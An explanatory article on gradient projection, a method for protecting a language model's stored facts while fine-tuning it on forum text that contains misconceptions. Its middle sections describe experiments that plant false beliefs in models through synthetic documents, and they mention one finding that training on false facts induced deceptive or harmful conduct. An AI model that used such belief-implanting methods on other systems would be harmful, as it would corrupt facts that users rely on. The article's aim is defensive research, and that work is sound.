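# Gradient projection for protecting a language model's facts from unreliable training text

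## How training on unreliable text changes what a model asserts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns what it can state about the world from its training documents, and further training on new documents changes what it states. Developers often want this change, but it becomes a problem when the new documents are useful in some respects and wrong in others, because the model tends to learn the false claims along with the vocabulary, tone and format. Gradient projection is one proposed remedy. Before each change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), it removes the part of the change that would move the model along a chosen direction, such as one computed from facts the developer trusts.

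A developer might want a model to read and write the way people do on a weightlifting forum. Posters there write "natty" for a lifter who takes no steroids and "recomp" for losing fat while gaining muscle, and they use their own format for training logs. Many also repeat the false claim that muscle turns into fat when a person stops lifting. The developer would want the model to learn the slang and the log format, but not the forum's beliefs about physiology.

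Ordinary training on a community's posts teaches a model the community's slang. In *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), models trained on one online community's posts predicted unseen text from that community much better than the original model did. Such training also seems to teach the model false claims. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) tracks scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, as models train on Moltbook, a forum whose posters are AI agents. Truthfulness fell as training continued, and it fell about as much when models trained on the same amount of Reddit text. False sentences may not be the only cause. In *KARMA* (2026), rewarding a model for the kind of text that social media users approve of lowered its factual ability, including in a version where the model never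 saw a Reddit post.

### How a model learns from text

Training works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next, averaged over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

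where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the model gives "fat" a probability of 2% after "when you stop lifting, muscle turns into", that position costs 3.9. At 90% it would cost 0.1.

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, one number per weight. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights $\theta$ in the opposite direction, giving the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples and $\eta$ is a small step size. Most optimisers used in practice also rescale $g$ first. Training consists of many thousands of these weight updates.

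The formula has no term for truth, so training treats "fat" and "natty" the same way, as tokens to predict. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the observed token is $p-1$, so a token the model gives a 2% probability gets a push of 0.98, while one it gives 90% gets a push of only 0.10. If anything, this favors false claims, because a claim that contradicts what the model already stores gets a stronger push, at the word that matters, than a claim the model would have made anyway.

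Developers apply this procedure at several stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and a vast corpus. Continued pretraining runs the same loss over further raw documents, usually to bring a model up to date or into a new field. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set, often of questions with model answers, though people use the word loosely for both. Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

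$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $r=64$ means training about 524,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the shape of the change and leaves its content open. It offers no protection to facts by itself, and several of the experiments below planted falsehoods through it.

### How to tell what a model has stored

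A stored fact is a claim that the model consistently prefers to its alternatives across differently worded questions. Researchers often call this a belief, without implying that the model is conscious.

The cheapest test compares two completions of the same prompt, one true and one counterfactual. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took the difference

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

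where $x$ might be "What animal runs the fastest?", $y^+$ "cheetah" and $y^-$ "tiger". A positive value counts as correct. The test needs no judge, but its verdict depends on which rival the researcher picks. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, worked out how misleading that can be. Suppose half of the training text answers a question correctly and the other half scatters over $N$ different wrong answers. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the truth 0.5 and each error $0.5/N$, and so it wins every pairwise comparison without preferring truth at all. In an 86-million-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. It held only 59.0% of the probability once Krestnikov counted every error that could have appeared, against the 50% that copying would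 produce.

Asking about a fact in many ways also guards against crediting a model with knowing the fact when it has only learned a phrase. Churina and colleagues used ten formats, including a plain question, a sentence to complete, a negated true-or-false item and a request for structured data. Researchers also let the model answer freely and have people or a second model grade the answer.

A stricter test is whether the model uses a claim it has learned in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

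Finally, a researcher can use probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a sentence) to predict whether the sentence is true. The researcher trains the probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applies it to the planted ones.

These tests can give very different results. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used that law in physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a passage stating it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built a game to measure the gap. They trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, with a thousand statements per country. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, the same models answered seven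 yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule converted the answers into a choice among eight cities. False choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than in models trained on the matching true statements. Direct questions can also understate the damage. In the smallest model, at half the dose, the true answer's lead over the false one shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token for the facts that still passed the direct test.

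Passing just one of these tests is weak evidence that a method protects a model's facts. A pairwise test shows only which of two alternatives the model favours, so it can miss a large change in how strongly the model favours it. A prompt that resembles the training sentences can bring out a memorised phrase, while a question about groups of cities needs the same information in another form. A probe can respond to anything that correlates with falsehood. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which a probe could use whether or not the model stored the claim as true.

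### What false text does to stored facts

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts, varying the share of texts that asserted the false version. The texts took the form of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news items, forum posts and academic prose. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, and 27 to 33% of the time when half were. When at least 90% were false, the rate passed 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% false texts upwards, but the detailed results do not support this. The share of ambiguous answers hardly changed, so the models had switched answers rather than become unsure. The switch tended to be sudden, after a long period with no visible change.

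The 10% result is less reassuring than it looks, because the training text contained nothing but these facts, with nine true statements on the same subjects for every false one. Few forums supply nine corrections per rumour, and a rumour that nobody on the forum contradicts is closer to the 100% condition.

Larger models are no safer, at least against text written to persuade. Synthetic document finetuning plants a claim in a model by training it on generated documents that all treat the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which the claim holds, with supporting detail and consequences. A language model then generated document types, ideas for documents, and full documents, and revised them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model would not bring up the claim constantly, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on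 the mixture with LoRA. The model usually applied the planted claims in downstream tasks and kept them when challenged. It also applied claims placed in a convincing prompt, but gave those up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used only 10,000 documents and a single pass over them, and its fine-tuned models also resisted pushback better than models that had only read the claim in a prompt.

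Plausibility made a large difference. The 24 claims ranged from recent events that could easily have happened, through technical errors such as a wrong explanation of why Roman concrete repairs itself, to absurdities like the inverse cube law. The model's acceptance of the absurd claims was easily undone. In a separate test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from both planted and ordinary truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before. This is bad for the developer, because the rumours most likely to take hold are also the ones a reader would find hardest to spot.

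Labelling false training documents as false does little to stop a model from learning their claims. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on documents asserting six fabricated claims raised the average rate at which it endorsed them from 2.5% to 92.4%. One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Surrounding each document with passages declaring the story a fabrication lowered the rate only to 88.6%. The model could understand the warnings, since it endorsed the claims only 15.3% of the time when the same labelled documents were placed in its prompt instead. This effect, called negation neglect, was weaker when the training documents also stated what really happened, with endorsement at 39.9%. Endorsement fell to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested with the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". A moderator's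 note pinned above a forum thread would therefore probably protect very little, while a post saying that muscle does not turn into fat would teach the model roughly the right thing.

All of these documents were artificial. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The false posts made up under 2% of the training tokens. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the trained models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. Fewer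 than half of the false answers repeated the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed most of them. The experiment was small. It covered one rumour and three training runs, one of which produced only 2 of the 15 false answers. Even so, it is the closest of these experiments to the example of the developer's forum.

It is less clear whether false text damages knowledge beyond the claims it contains. One set of experiments fine-tuned Llama-3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on absurd falsehoods and used probes to score simple, unrelated statements. In the larger model, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogue did not change the gap, but training on mathematical reasoning problems shrank it to 0.75, so training on an unfamiliar subject can have about as much effect as training on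 falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu's controls similarly suggest that most of the general loss comes from the extra training itself. After training on false capitals, one model scored 4.39 points below its original level on a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.31 points below a copy trained on the true capitals. False text may have a wider effect on behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on false facts induced misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive conduct well outside the subject of the training text.

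Correcting a model's facts after it has trained on false ones works less well than protecting them from the start. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained a model on the true capitals, it again preferred them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a city at random, while models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining. This result comes from a single model, and the effect was much milder when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Even so, it means that correct answers on a factual quiz are weak evidence that retraining has fully repaired a model.

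### Why random errors wash out and repeated ones do not

Peng and Jin (2025) provide good evidence on the other side in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on web text in which they had replaced up to half of the tokens the model had to predict with random tokens from the vocabulary. They kept the amount of correct material constant. Loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

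Nearly all of that rise in loss comes from the model learning to hedge against the corrupted targets. A model that had learned the language perfectly well, and had also learned that half of its targets are noise, would halve the probability it gives to each true continuation. This would raise its loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the observed rise is 0.72.

This happens because gradients from clean examples add up faster than gradients from corrupted ones. Peng and Jin compared the directions of gradients from individual examples in an untrained GPT-2. Those from clean examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, so they largely pointed the same way. Those from corrupted examples had a similarity of about 0.001, both with one another and with the clean ones. The sum of the gradients grows in proportion to the number of examples when they point the same way, but only with the square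 root of that number when their directions are unrelated. Doubling the batch from four examples to eight multiplied the size of the clean sum by 1.88 and the corrupted sum by 1.45, and in a batch of thousands the clean part dominates.

Every post that repeats a rumour trains the model to predict the same word in a similar place, so the gradients point in similar directions and accumulate just as those of true statements do. Random errors lack this consistency. Peng and Jin showed the difference with image classifiers. With half of the labels wrong at random, accuracy on a ten-class problem was 85.35%. When each wrong label was always the next class in the list, accuracy fell to 40.72%. The right and wrong labels were then equally common, so no classifier could do much better than guess between them. With 23% of the labels wrong, the consistent error did no more harm than the random one. Consistent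 errors therefore become more harmful than random ones as the false version approaches the true one in frequency.

Krestnikov found the same pattern in language models trained from scratch on mathematics. When the errors were random, models above a certain size gave the correct solution somewhat more than half of the probability. When one false rule generated all the errors, the correct solution's share stayed within a point or so of 50% in every model from 418 million to about 3 billion parameters. The result then depended on frequency. With three false solutions for every two true ones, a small model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with four to one, in 90%. The models also showed no preference for the truth when names in Wikipedia paragraphs were replaced consistently, for example every "France" with "Japan". These models were small and the text mostly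 artificial, and for unexplained reasons the truth was favoured over one of the single-rule errors. Even so, next-token training seems to favour true statements only to the extent that they are regular and frequent.

Fine-tuning on a forum removes even that benefit. The averaging in Peng and Jin's experiment works because the training data keeps including correct text on the same question. A weightlifting forum may contain four hundred posts saying that muscle turns into fat, but no physiology textbook, so only the model's starting weights limit the effect of the gradients from those posts.

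### Two goals at once

A protective method therefore has two goals. The model must keep the facts it stored before training, whether they are tested by direct comparison, by rewording, in downstream tasks or under pressure. It must also learn the useful remainder of the text, which for the forum means its slang, abbreviations and training logs. Meeting only one goal is trivial, since a developer can keep every old fact by never training the model, or teach it the slang by training it in the ordinary way. Measuring the second goal takes some care, because ordinary training improves a model's predictions of forum text partly by teaching it to predict the forum's false claims. A model that had learned the slang and kept its facts about physiology should predict the word "fat" less well than an ordinarily trained model, and the rest of the post about as well.

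## How gradient projection works

At each training step, gradient projection uses the gradient $g$ of the loss on the forum text and a reference direction $f$ along which the weights should not move. For example, $f$ could be the gradient of the loss on a trusted sentence such as "Muscle does not turn into fat".

### The formula for one direction

An ordinary step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g$. If $F$ is the loss on the trusted sentence, the step changes it by about

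$$F(\theta-\eta g)-F(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(f\cdot g),$$

where the dot product $f\cdot g$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation: it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current weights, which is accurate only for small steps. When the dot product is positive, learning the forum text also lowers the loss on the fact. When it is negative, learning the text raises that loss.

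The developer wants a step that leaves $F$ alone and otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have done. So the task is to find, among all vectors $g'$ with $f\cdot g'=0$, the one that minimises $\tfrac12\lVert g-g'\rVert^2$. The difference between $g$ and that closest vector has to be a multiple of $f$, because any other difference would add distance without helping to meet the condition. Writing $g'=g-cf$ and solving $f\cdot g'=0$ for $c$ gives

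$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot f}{f\cdot f}\,f.$$

To first order, the projected step lowers the text loss by $\eta\,(g\cdot g') = \eta\lVert g'\rVert^2$, which is never negative. This is $1-\cos^2\varphi$ times the reduction from an unprojected step, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients $g$ and $f$. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, projection makes the reduction 1% smaller. If they are exactly parallel or opposed, the projected step is zero. A text that contradicted the fact and taught nothing else would therefore produce no update, which is what the developer wants.

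Take a model with only two weights, a fact gradient $f=(1,1)$ and a text gradient $g=(-3,1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so an ordinary step raises the fact loss by $2\eta$, while the text loss falls by $g\cdot g=10$ times $\eta$. Since $f\cdot f=2$, the projected gradient is

$$g'=(-3,1)-\frac{-2}{2}(1,1)=(-2,2).$$

Now $f\cdot g'=0$, so the fact loss does not change to first order, and the text loss falls by $8\eta$, which is 80% of its decrease without projection.

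The guarantee covers only the quantity whose gradient is $f$. A reworded question about muscle and fat has its own gradient, and the more that gradient differs from $f$, the less the projection protects the answer. The projection also removes the same 20% whether the two gradients overlap because of the false claim or because of a harmless phrase that the forum and the trusted sentence share.

### Four versions, 2018 to 2021

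Gradient projection comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. Researchers developed it mainly on small image classifiers. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), a 2017 algorithm, stored examples from every earlier task and ruled out any step that would raise the loss on any of those tasks. This meant solving a small optimisation problem at nearly every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced the separate conditions with a single one, $f\cdot g'\ge 0$, where $f$ is the gradient on a random batch of stored examples from all earlier tasks. A-GEM leaves $g$ unchanged if it already meets this condition, and otherwise uses the formula above to find the closest permitted vector, which has $f\cdot g'=0$. This is conflict-only projection, which changes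 a gradient only when it would raise the loss on the stored examples.

The simplification reduced accuracy only slightly. On a series of digit-recognition tasks with scrambled pixels, A-GEM finished with an average accuracy of 89.1%, against 89.5% for GEM and 47.9% for ordinary training. But GEM did better on the task whose accuracy fell most, because A-GEM permits a step that harms one task as long as the average loss does not rise. If a developer used A-GEM to protect several hundred trusted facts, training on a popular rumour could make the model get one of them wrong while the average loss held steady.

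Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, applied the projection at every step and against many directions at once. Their algorithm stores gradients $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and converts them into perpendicular vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ that span the same subspace. With these scaled to unit length and placed in the columns of a matrix $U$, the projected gradient is

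$$g'=g-UU^{\top}g=g-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

The conversion is needed because two paraphrases of a fact can have almost the same gradient, and subtracting the component along each of them separately removes it twice. In the example above, that would give $(-1,3)$, which is no longer orthogonal to $f$. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the formula with the raw stored gradients, a form that is correct only if those gradients are already perpendicular.

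Always-on projection also discards updates that would have helped. If the text gradient had been $(3,-1)$, an ordinary step would have lowered the fact loss by $2\eta$. Conflict-only projection leaves this gradient unchanged, while always-on projection cuts it to $(2,-2)$ and loses the improvement. But conflict-only projection has a side effect. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so $g\cdot f$ will often be positive or negative by chance. Projecting only the negative cases leaves a net push towards lower loss on the trusted set, so the model in effect trains slightly on those few sentences. A developer who wants no movement either way along a direction needs the always-on rule.

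Farajtabar and colleagues also chose to hold constant the model's raw score for the correct answer instead of its loss, so Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores the gradient of that score. The gradient of a loss is the gradient of the model's output multiplied by the model's error, so it nearly vanishes for an example the model has already learned. When a language model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, for example, the error is only 0.01. The loss gradient of a well-known sentence therefore comes mostly from the words the model predicts badly, which may have little to do with the sentence's claim. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) also point out in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* that the gradient of the raw score remains informative however small the error is. For the forum, a natural counterpart to the raw score would be the difference between the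 model's scores for a true and a false completion.

Conflict-only projection reappeared in 2020 as a method for training on several tasks at once, when Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. PCGrad compares the gradients of all the tasks in a batch and projects each one against any other it conflicts with. They argued that conflict does little harm by itself, but becomes damaging when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. For two convex losses, they proved that PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients directly oppose each other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objected that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. This matters less for protecting facts, because the developer projects only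 the text gradient and can accept a standstill between a fact and its contradiction.

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, projected against a layer's inputs instead of against gradients. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output on $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, so a change with $\Delta W x=0$ has no effect on that input. Researchers say that such a change lies in the null space of the stored inputs. Saha and colleagues run examples of an old task through the network, find the main directions $M$ among the inputs that reach each layer, and replace the layer's gradient $G$ with

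$$G'=G-GMM^{\top}.$$

For each row of the weight matrix this is the same calculation as before, with $x$ in the place of $f$.

This version gives a stronger guarantee than one based on output gradients, which describe how the model's answer changes only for very small steps. If $\Delta W x=0$, the layer's output on $x$ stays exactly the same after a step of any size. If every layer meets this condition and all other weights stay frozen, the network's output on the stored examples also stays the same. In practice, Saha and colleagues keep only enough directions to capture most of the variation in the inputs (95 to 99% in the digit experiment), so some interference remains.

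The stronger guarantee leaves the model fewer directions in which to learn. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions has only 4,096 independent directions, and every token of every trusted sentence supplies an input vector. Saha and colleagues had protected 78% of the space after five unrelated image datasets, and once all of it is protected, the network can learn nothing more. AlphaEdit, a method for editing individual facts in language models, relies on a similar null space.

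### Why the optimiser can undo the projection

The formulas above assume that the weights move in exact proportion to the projected gradient. That holds for plain gradient descent, which Farajtabar et al. and Saha et al. used. But developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep a running average of each weight's gradient and divide it by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so each weight effectively has its own step size.

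Suppose the optimiser uses a step size of $\eta$ for the first weight in the example and $0.25\eta$ for the second. The projected gradient $(-2,2)$ now moves the weights by $\eta(2,-0.5)$, and the fact loss rises by $1.5\eta$.

| Procedure | Change in weights | Change in fact loss | Change in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal step sizes, no projection | $\eta(3,-1)$ | $+2\eta$ | $-10\eta$ |
| Equal step sizes, projection | $\eta(2,-2)$ | $0$ | $-8\eta$ |
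| Unequal step sizes, no projection | $\eta(3,-0.25)$ | $+2.75\eta$ | $-9.25\eta$ |
| Gradient projected, then rescaled | $\eta(2,-0.5)$ | $+1.5\eta$ | $-6.5\eta$ |
| Gradient rescaled, then projected | $\eta(1.625,-1.625)$ | $0$ | $-6.5\eta$ |

In this example, projecting the gradient before it reaches the optimiser removes less than half of the harm, while projecting the optimiser's step removes all of it with the same first-order progress on the text. Adam's running average is a further problem because it includes earlier gradients, which were orthogonal to earlier values of $f$ but may not be orthogonal to the current one.

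Projecting the gradient first is nonetheless common. Yu and colleagues recommended passing the projected gradient to Adam or any other optimiser. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with AdamW in a method that trains models to answer harmless requests without weakening their refusal of harmful ones.

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) compared projecting the gradient with projecting the update Adam computes from it. They fine-tuned a language model of half a billion parameters for 60 Adam steps on eight examples, while protecting the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. All the procedures fitted the eight examples almost perfectly. Without projection, the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0. Projecting the gradient reduced this rise to 0.72, but 69% of the total weight change still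 lay in protected directions. Projecting the update left no change in those directions, and the loss rose by 0.13.

The 69% figure probably overstates the problem for someone protecting a few facts. Chavan and colleagues protected 99% of the directions on each side of every matrix, so any change outside the permitted space was almost certain to land in the protected part. More surprisingly, projecting both the gradient and the finished step also eliminated the leakage, yet the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 3.28. One likely reason is that Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient beforehand does not shrink the step and may enlarge it in the few directions that are left.

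In *Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model while keeping what it learned from the rest. They prove that a small step leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged to first order if and only if the step is orthogonal to the gradients of all the retained examples in the optimiser's geometry.

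That geometry is a way of measuring lengths and angles that allows for the optimiser's step sizes. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of step sizes and $H=D^{-1}$, the inner product of two vectors is $u^{\top}Hv$, and the gradient in this geometry is $H^{-1}f$. The inner product of that gradient with a step $\Delta\theta$ is then

$$(H^{-1}f)^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta=f\cdot\Delta\theta .$$

The step sizes cancel, so the condition for safety is the usual one, $f\cdot\Delta\theta=0$, as long as $\Delta\theta$ is the step the optimiser actually applies.

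The geometry does affect which of the safe steps is best. For a single reference direction, the safe step that makes the most progress for its size, as measured in the optimiser's geometry, is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,D\!\left(g-\frac{f\cdot Dg}{f\cdot Df}\,f\right).$$

To first order, this step never raises the text loss. The simpler procedure in the last row of the table, which applies the ordinary formula to the finished step, can raise it. For example, with a text gradient of $(-1,-3)$ and the same step sizes, it would leave the fact loss unchanged but raise the text loss by $0.25\eta$.

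To protect each fact, the step must be orthogonal to the gradient of every retained example. A step that is orthogonal only to the average gradient, as in A-GEM, can raise the loss on one fact and lower it on another by the same amount.

### Why small steps add up

Even a perfectly orthogonal step has some effect, because a loss surface curves. Including the next term of the approximation, a total movement $d$ changes the fact loss by

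$$F(\theta+d)-F(\theta)\approx f\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Kd,$$

where the matrix $K$ holds the second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature. Projection sets the term $f\cdot d$ to zero and leaves the other one untouched.

In the two-weight example, let $K$ be the identity matrix, so that the fact loss curves equally in every direction, and let $\eta=0.01$. One projected step adds only 0.0004 to the fact loss. After 100 steps of plain gradient descent along the same $g'=(-2,2)$, without recomputing $f$, the weights have moved by $d=(2,-2)$. The first-order term is still zero, but the second-order term is now $\tfrac12(4+4)=4$. This is 10,000 times its value after one step, because the term grows with the square of the distance. Training with the original gradient would have raised the fact loss by 7 over the same 100 steps, so the projection has prevented less than half of the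 increase.

The fact gradient has changed, but the reference direction has not. At the new weights the gradient is $f+d=(3,-1)$, and another step along $g'$ would raise the fact loss by $8\eta$, four times as much as the first unprojected step. If the developer had recomputed $f$ before each step, with the text gradient staying at $(-3,1)$, the total rise in the fact loss would have stayed below 0.05.

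Orthogonal Gradient Descent is vulnerable to this problem because it assumes that data from earlier tasks is no longer available. It keeps the gradients computed at the end of each task and relies on the weights staying close to their values at that point. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the method worse because they moved the weights too far. After five scrambled-digit tasks, its accuracy on the first task was 79.5%, compared with 85.5% for A-GEM, which recomputes its reference gradient from stored examples, and 60.6% for ordinary training. Orthogonal Gradient Descent and A-GEM were about equally accurate on the later tasks. They also differ in other ways, so the gap on the first task suggests, but doesn't show, that outdated gradients reduced accuracy.

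Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealised setting, which extremely wide networks approach, the gradients of the outputs hardly change during training. They also stress that how much these gradients vary in practice affects how well the method works. The proof's assumptions therefore exclude the failure in the example, and whether real fine-tuning runs satisfy them closely enough has to be tested experimentally.

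A developer with a trusted set is better placed because the facts remain available, so the program can recompute their gradients at any time. Gradients recomputed on a fixed set of sentences still correspond to the same facts. Chavan and colleagues instead take their protected directions from the model's weights, so recomputing them protects the model as it is now, including any damage already done. They found that recomputing the directions every ten steps improved learning of the new task but reduced earlier abilities by about three to five points.

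### Using curvature in place of a linear condition

The second-order term matters most for the facts a model knows best. At a minimum of the fact loss, the gradient is zero, so every step satisfies $f\cdot\Delta\theta=0$ and all of the damage comes through curvature. A projection based on that gradient therefore doesn't protect these facts.

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) start from this case. They want to change particular answers in a language model while preserving its general abilities, which they represent by a reference set of ordinary text. Ideally, the total movement $d$ would keep $d^{\top}Kd$ below a small tolerance. To approximate this, they find the directions in which the reference loss curves most and remove them from every update. The weights can move a long way along the remaining low-curvature directions before the reference loss rises much.

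The approach works only if the curvature is uneven. In the two-weight example, the curvature is the same in every direction, so no direction would be safe. However, according to earlier work that Ikram and colleagues cite, large networks have high curvature in relatively few directions and very little in the rest.

Real language models rarely reach an exact minimum, so the Gauss–Newton matrix replaces $K$. It measures how strongly a small weight change alters the model's predictions, and it doesn't require the gradient to be zero. Moving the weights along a direction with zero Gauss–Newton curvature leaves the predicted probabilities on the reference text, and therefore the loss, unchanged to first order.

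The curvature condition is looser than the input condition, which restricts updates to the null space of a layer's inputs. An update that doesn't change a layer's output can't change the final predictions. But some updates change the layer's output without changing the predictions, because later layers may cancel the change or be unaffected by it. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for any single layer, the curvature condition permits every update that the input condition permits, and usually many more.

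In a test that inserted 3,000 answers into Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time after training with gradient projection, compared with 46.8% after standard fine-tuning. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 73.5 to 76.0 with projection but fell to 50.0 with standard fine-tuning. On a test of following instructions, the original model scored 69.3, and it scored 67.9 after projection and 45.0 after standard fine-tuning. A reference set of 100 samples was enough to preserve most of the model's general ability.

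These results are evidence that curvature projection protects skills, but much weaker evidence that it protects facts, because even standard fine-tuning only lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.5 to 69.3. The experiment also used short question-and-answer edits, which are very different from millions of tokens of forum posts. In addition, the curvature is only a local measurement. In a small experiment with image classifiers, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the protected directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

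### Memory and computing costs

A reference direction has one number for every trained weight. At two bytes per number, one direction for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 directions per task for their small digit classifiers, which would take 3.2 terabytes for the larger model. Each update also needs a dot product with every stored direction. *FOGO* (2026) describes these requirements as prohibitive for large models, and compresses updates with a random matrix that roughly preserves the distances between them.

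The table compares the extra storage for one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights.

| Method | What it keeps | Extra numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | One reference gradient, plus the stored examples | 16.8 million |
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent, 200 directions | 200 gradients | 3.4 billion |
| Gradient Projection Memory | Main input directions of the layer | At most 16.8 million |
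| CrispEdit | Two sets of curvature directions and a mask | 50 million |

CrispEdit's figure depends on an approximation, because the full curvature matrix for this layer would have about 280 trillion entries. Ikram and colleagues replace it with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The program rotates each gradient into the directions these matrices define, sets the high-curvature entries to zero, and rotates the result back, all without building the full matrix.

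Computing time depends mainly on how often the reference direction changes. A-GEM calculates a second gradient at every step. It trained on the digit tasks in 477 seconds, compared with 186 for ordinary training and 3,442 for GEM. On a larger set of animal photographs, it took only about a quarter longer than ordinary training. Gradient Projection Memory does most of its extra work once per task. In Saha and colleagues' own digit experiment, it took 245 seconds, compared with 1,658 for Orthogonal Gradient Descent, and used about 1/400 as much memory. CrispEdit made its 3,000 edits in about four minutes, roughly as long as standard fine-tuning, and a developer can reuse the curvature calculation for later edits.

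Gradient projection takes less memory and computation with LoRA, because the reference direction needs entries only for the small added matrices. The method in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* projects against ten directions and adds LoRA matrices of rank 16 to about a third of the model's layers. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, ten directions at that rank would take 1.3 million numbers, less than a tenth of what a single direction needs for the full matrix.

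## The case for projecting against trusted facts

A developer who wants to train a model on a weightlifting forum rarely has a list of the forum's errors. Making one would mean checking every post, after which the developer could delete the false ones. Correct statements about physiology are much easier to get, and a few hundred are enough to compute a reference direction. The program can then remove from every update the part that would change the model's loss on those statements.

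Gradient projection works without identifying false claims. One post might state that muscle turns into fat, another might say that retired lifters "melt", and a third might only contain a joke about it. If training on any of these posts would make the model less likely to give the trusted answer, projection cancels that effect to first order. A filter would have to catch all three. Labelling them as false would do little, since models learn claims from documents labelled false almost as readily as from unlabelled ones.

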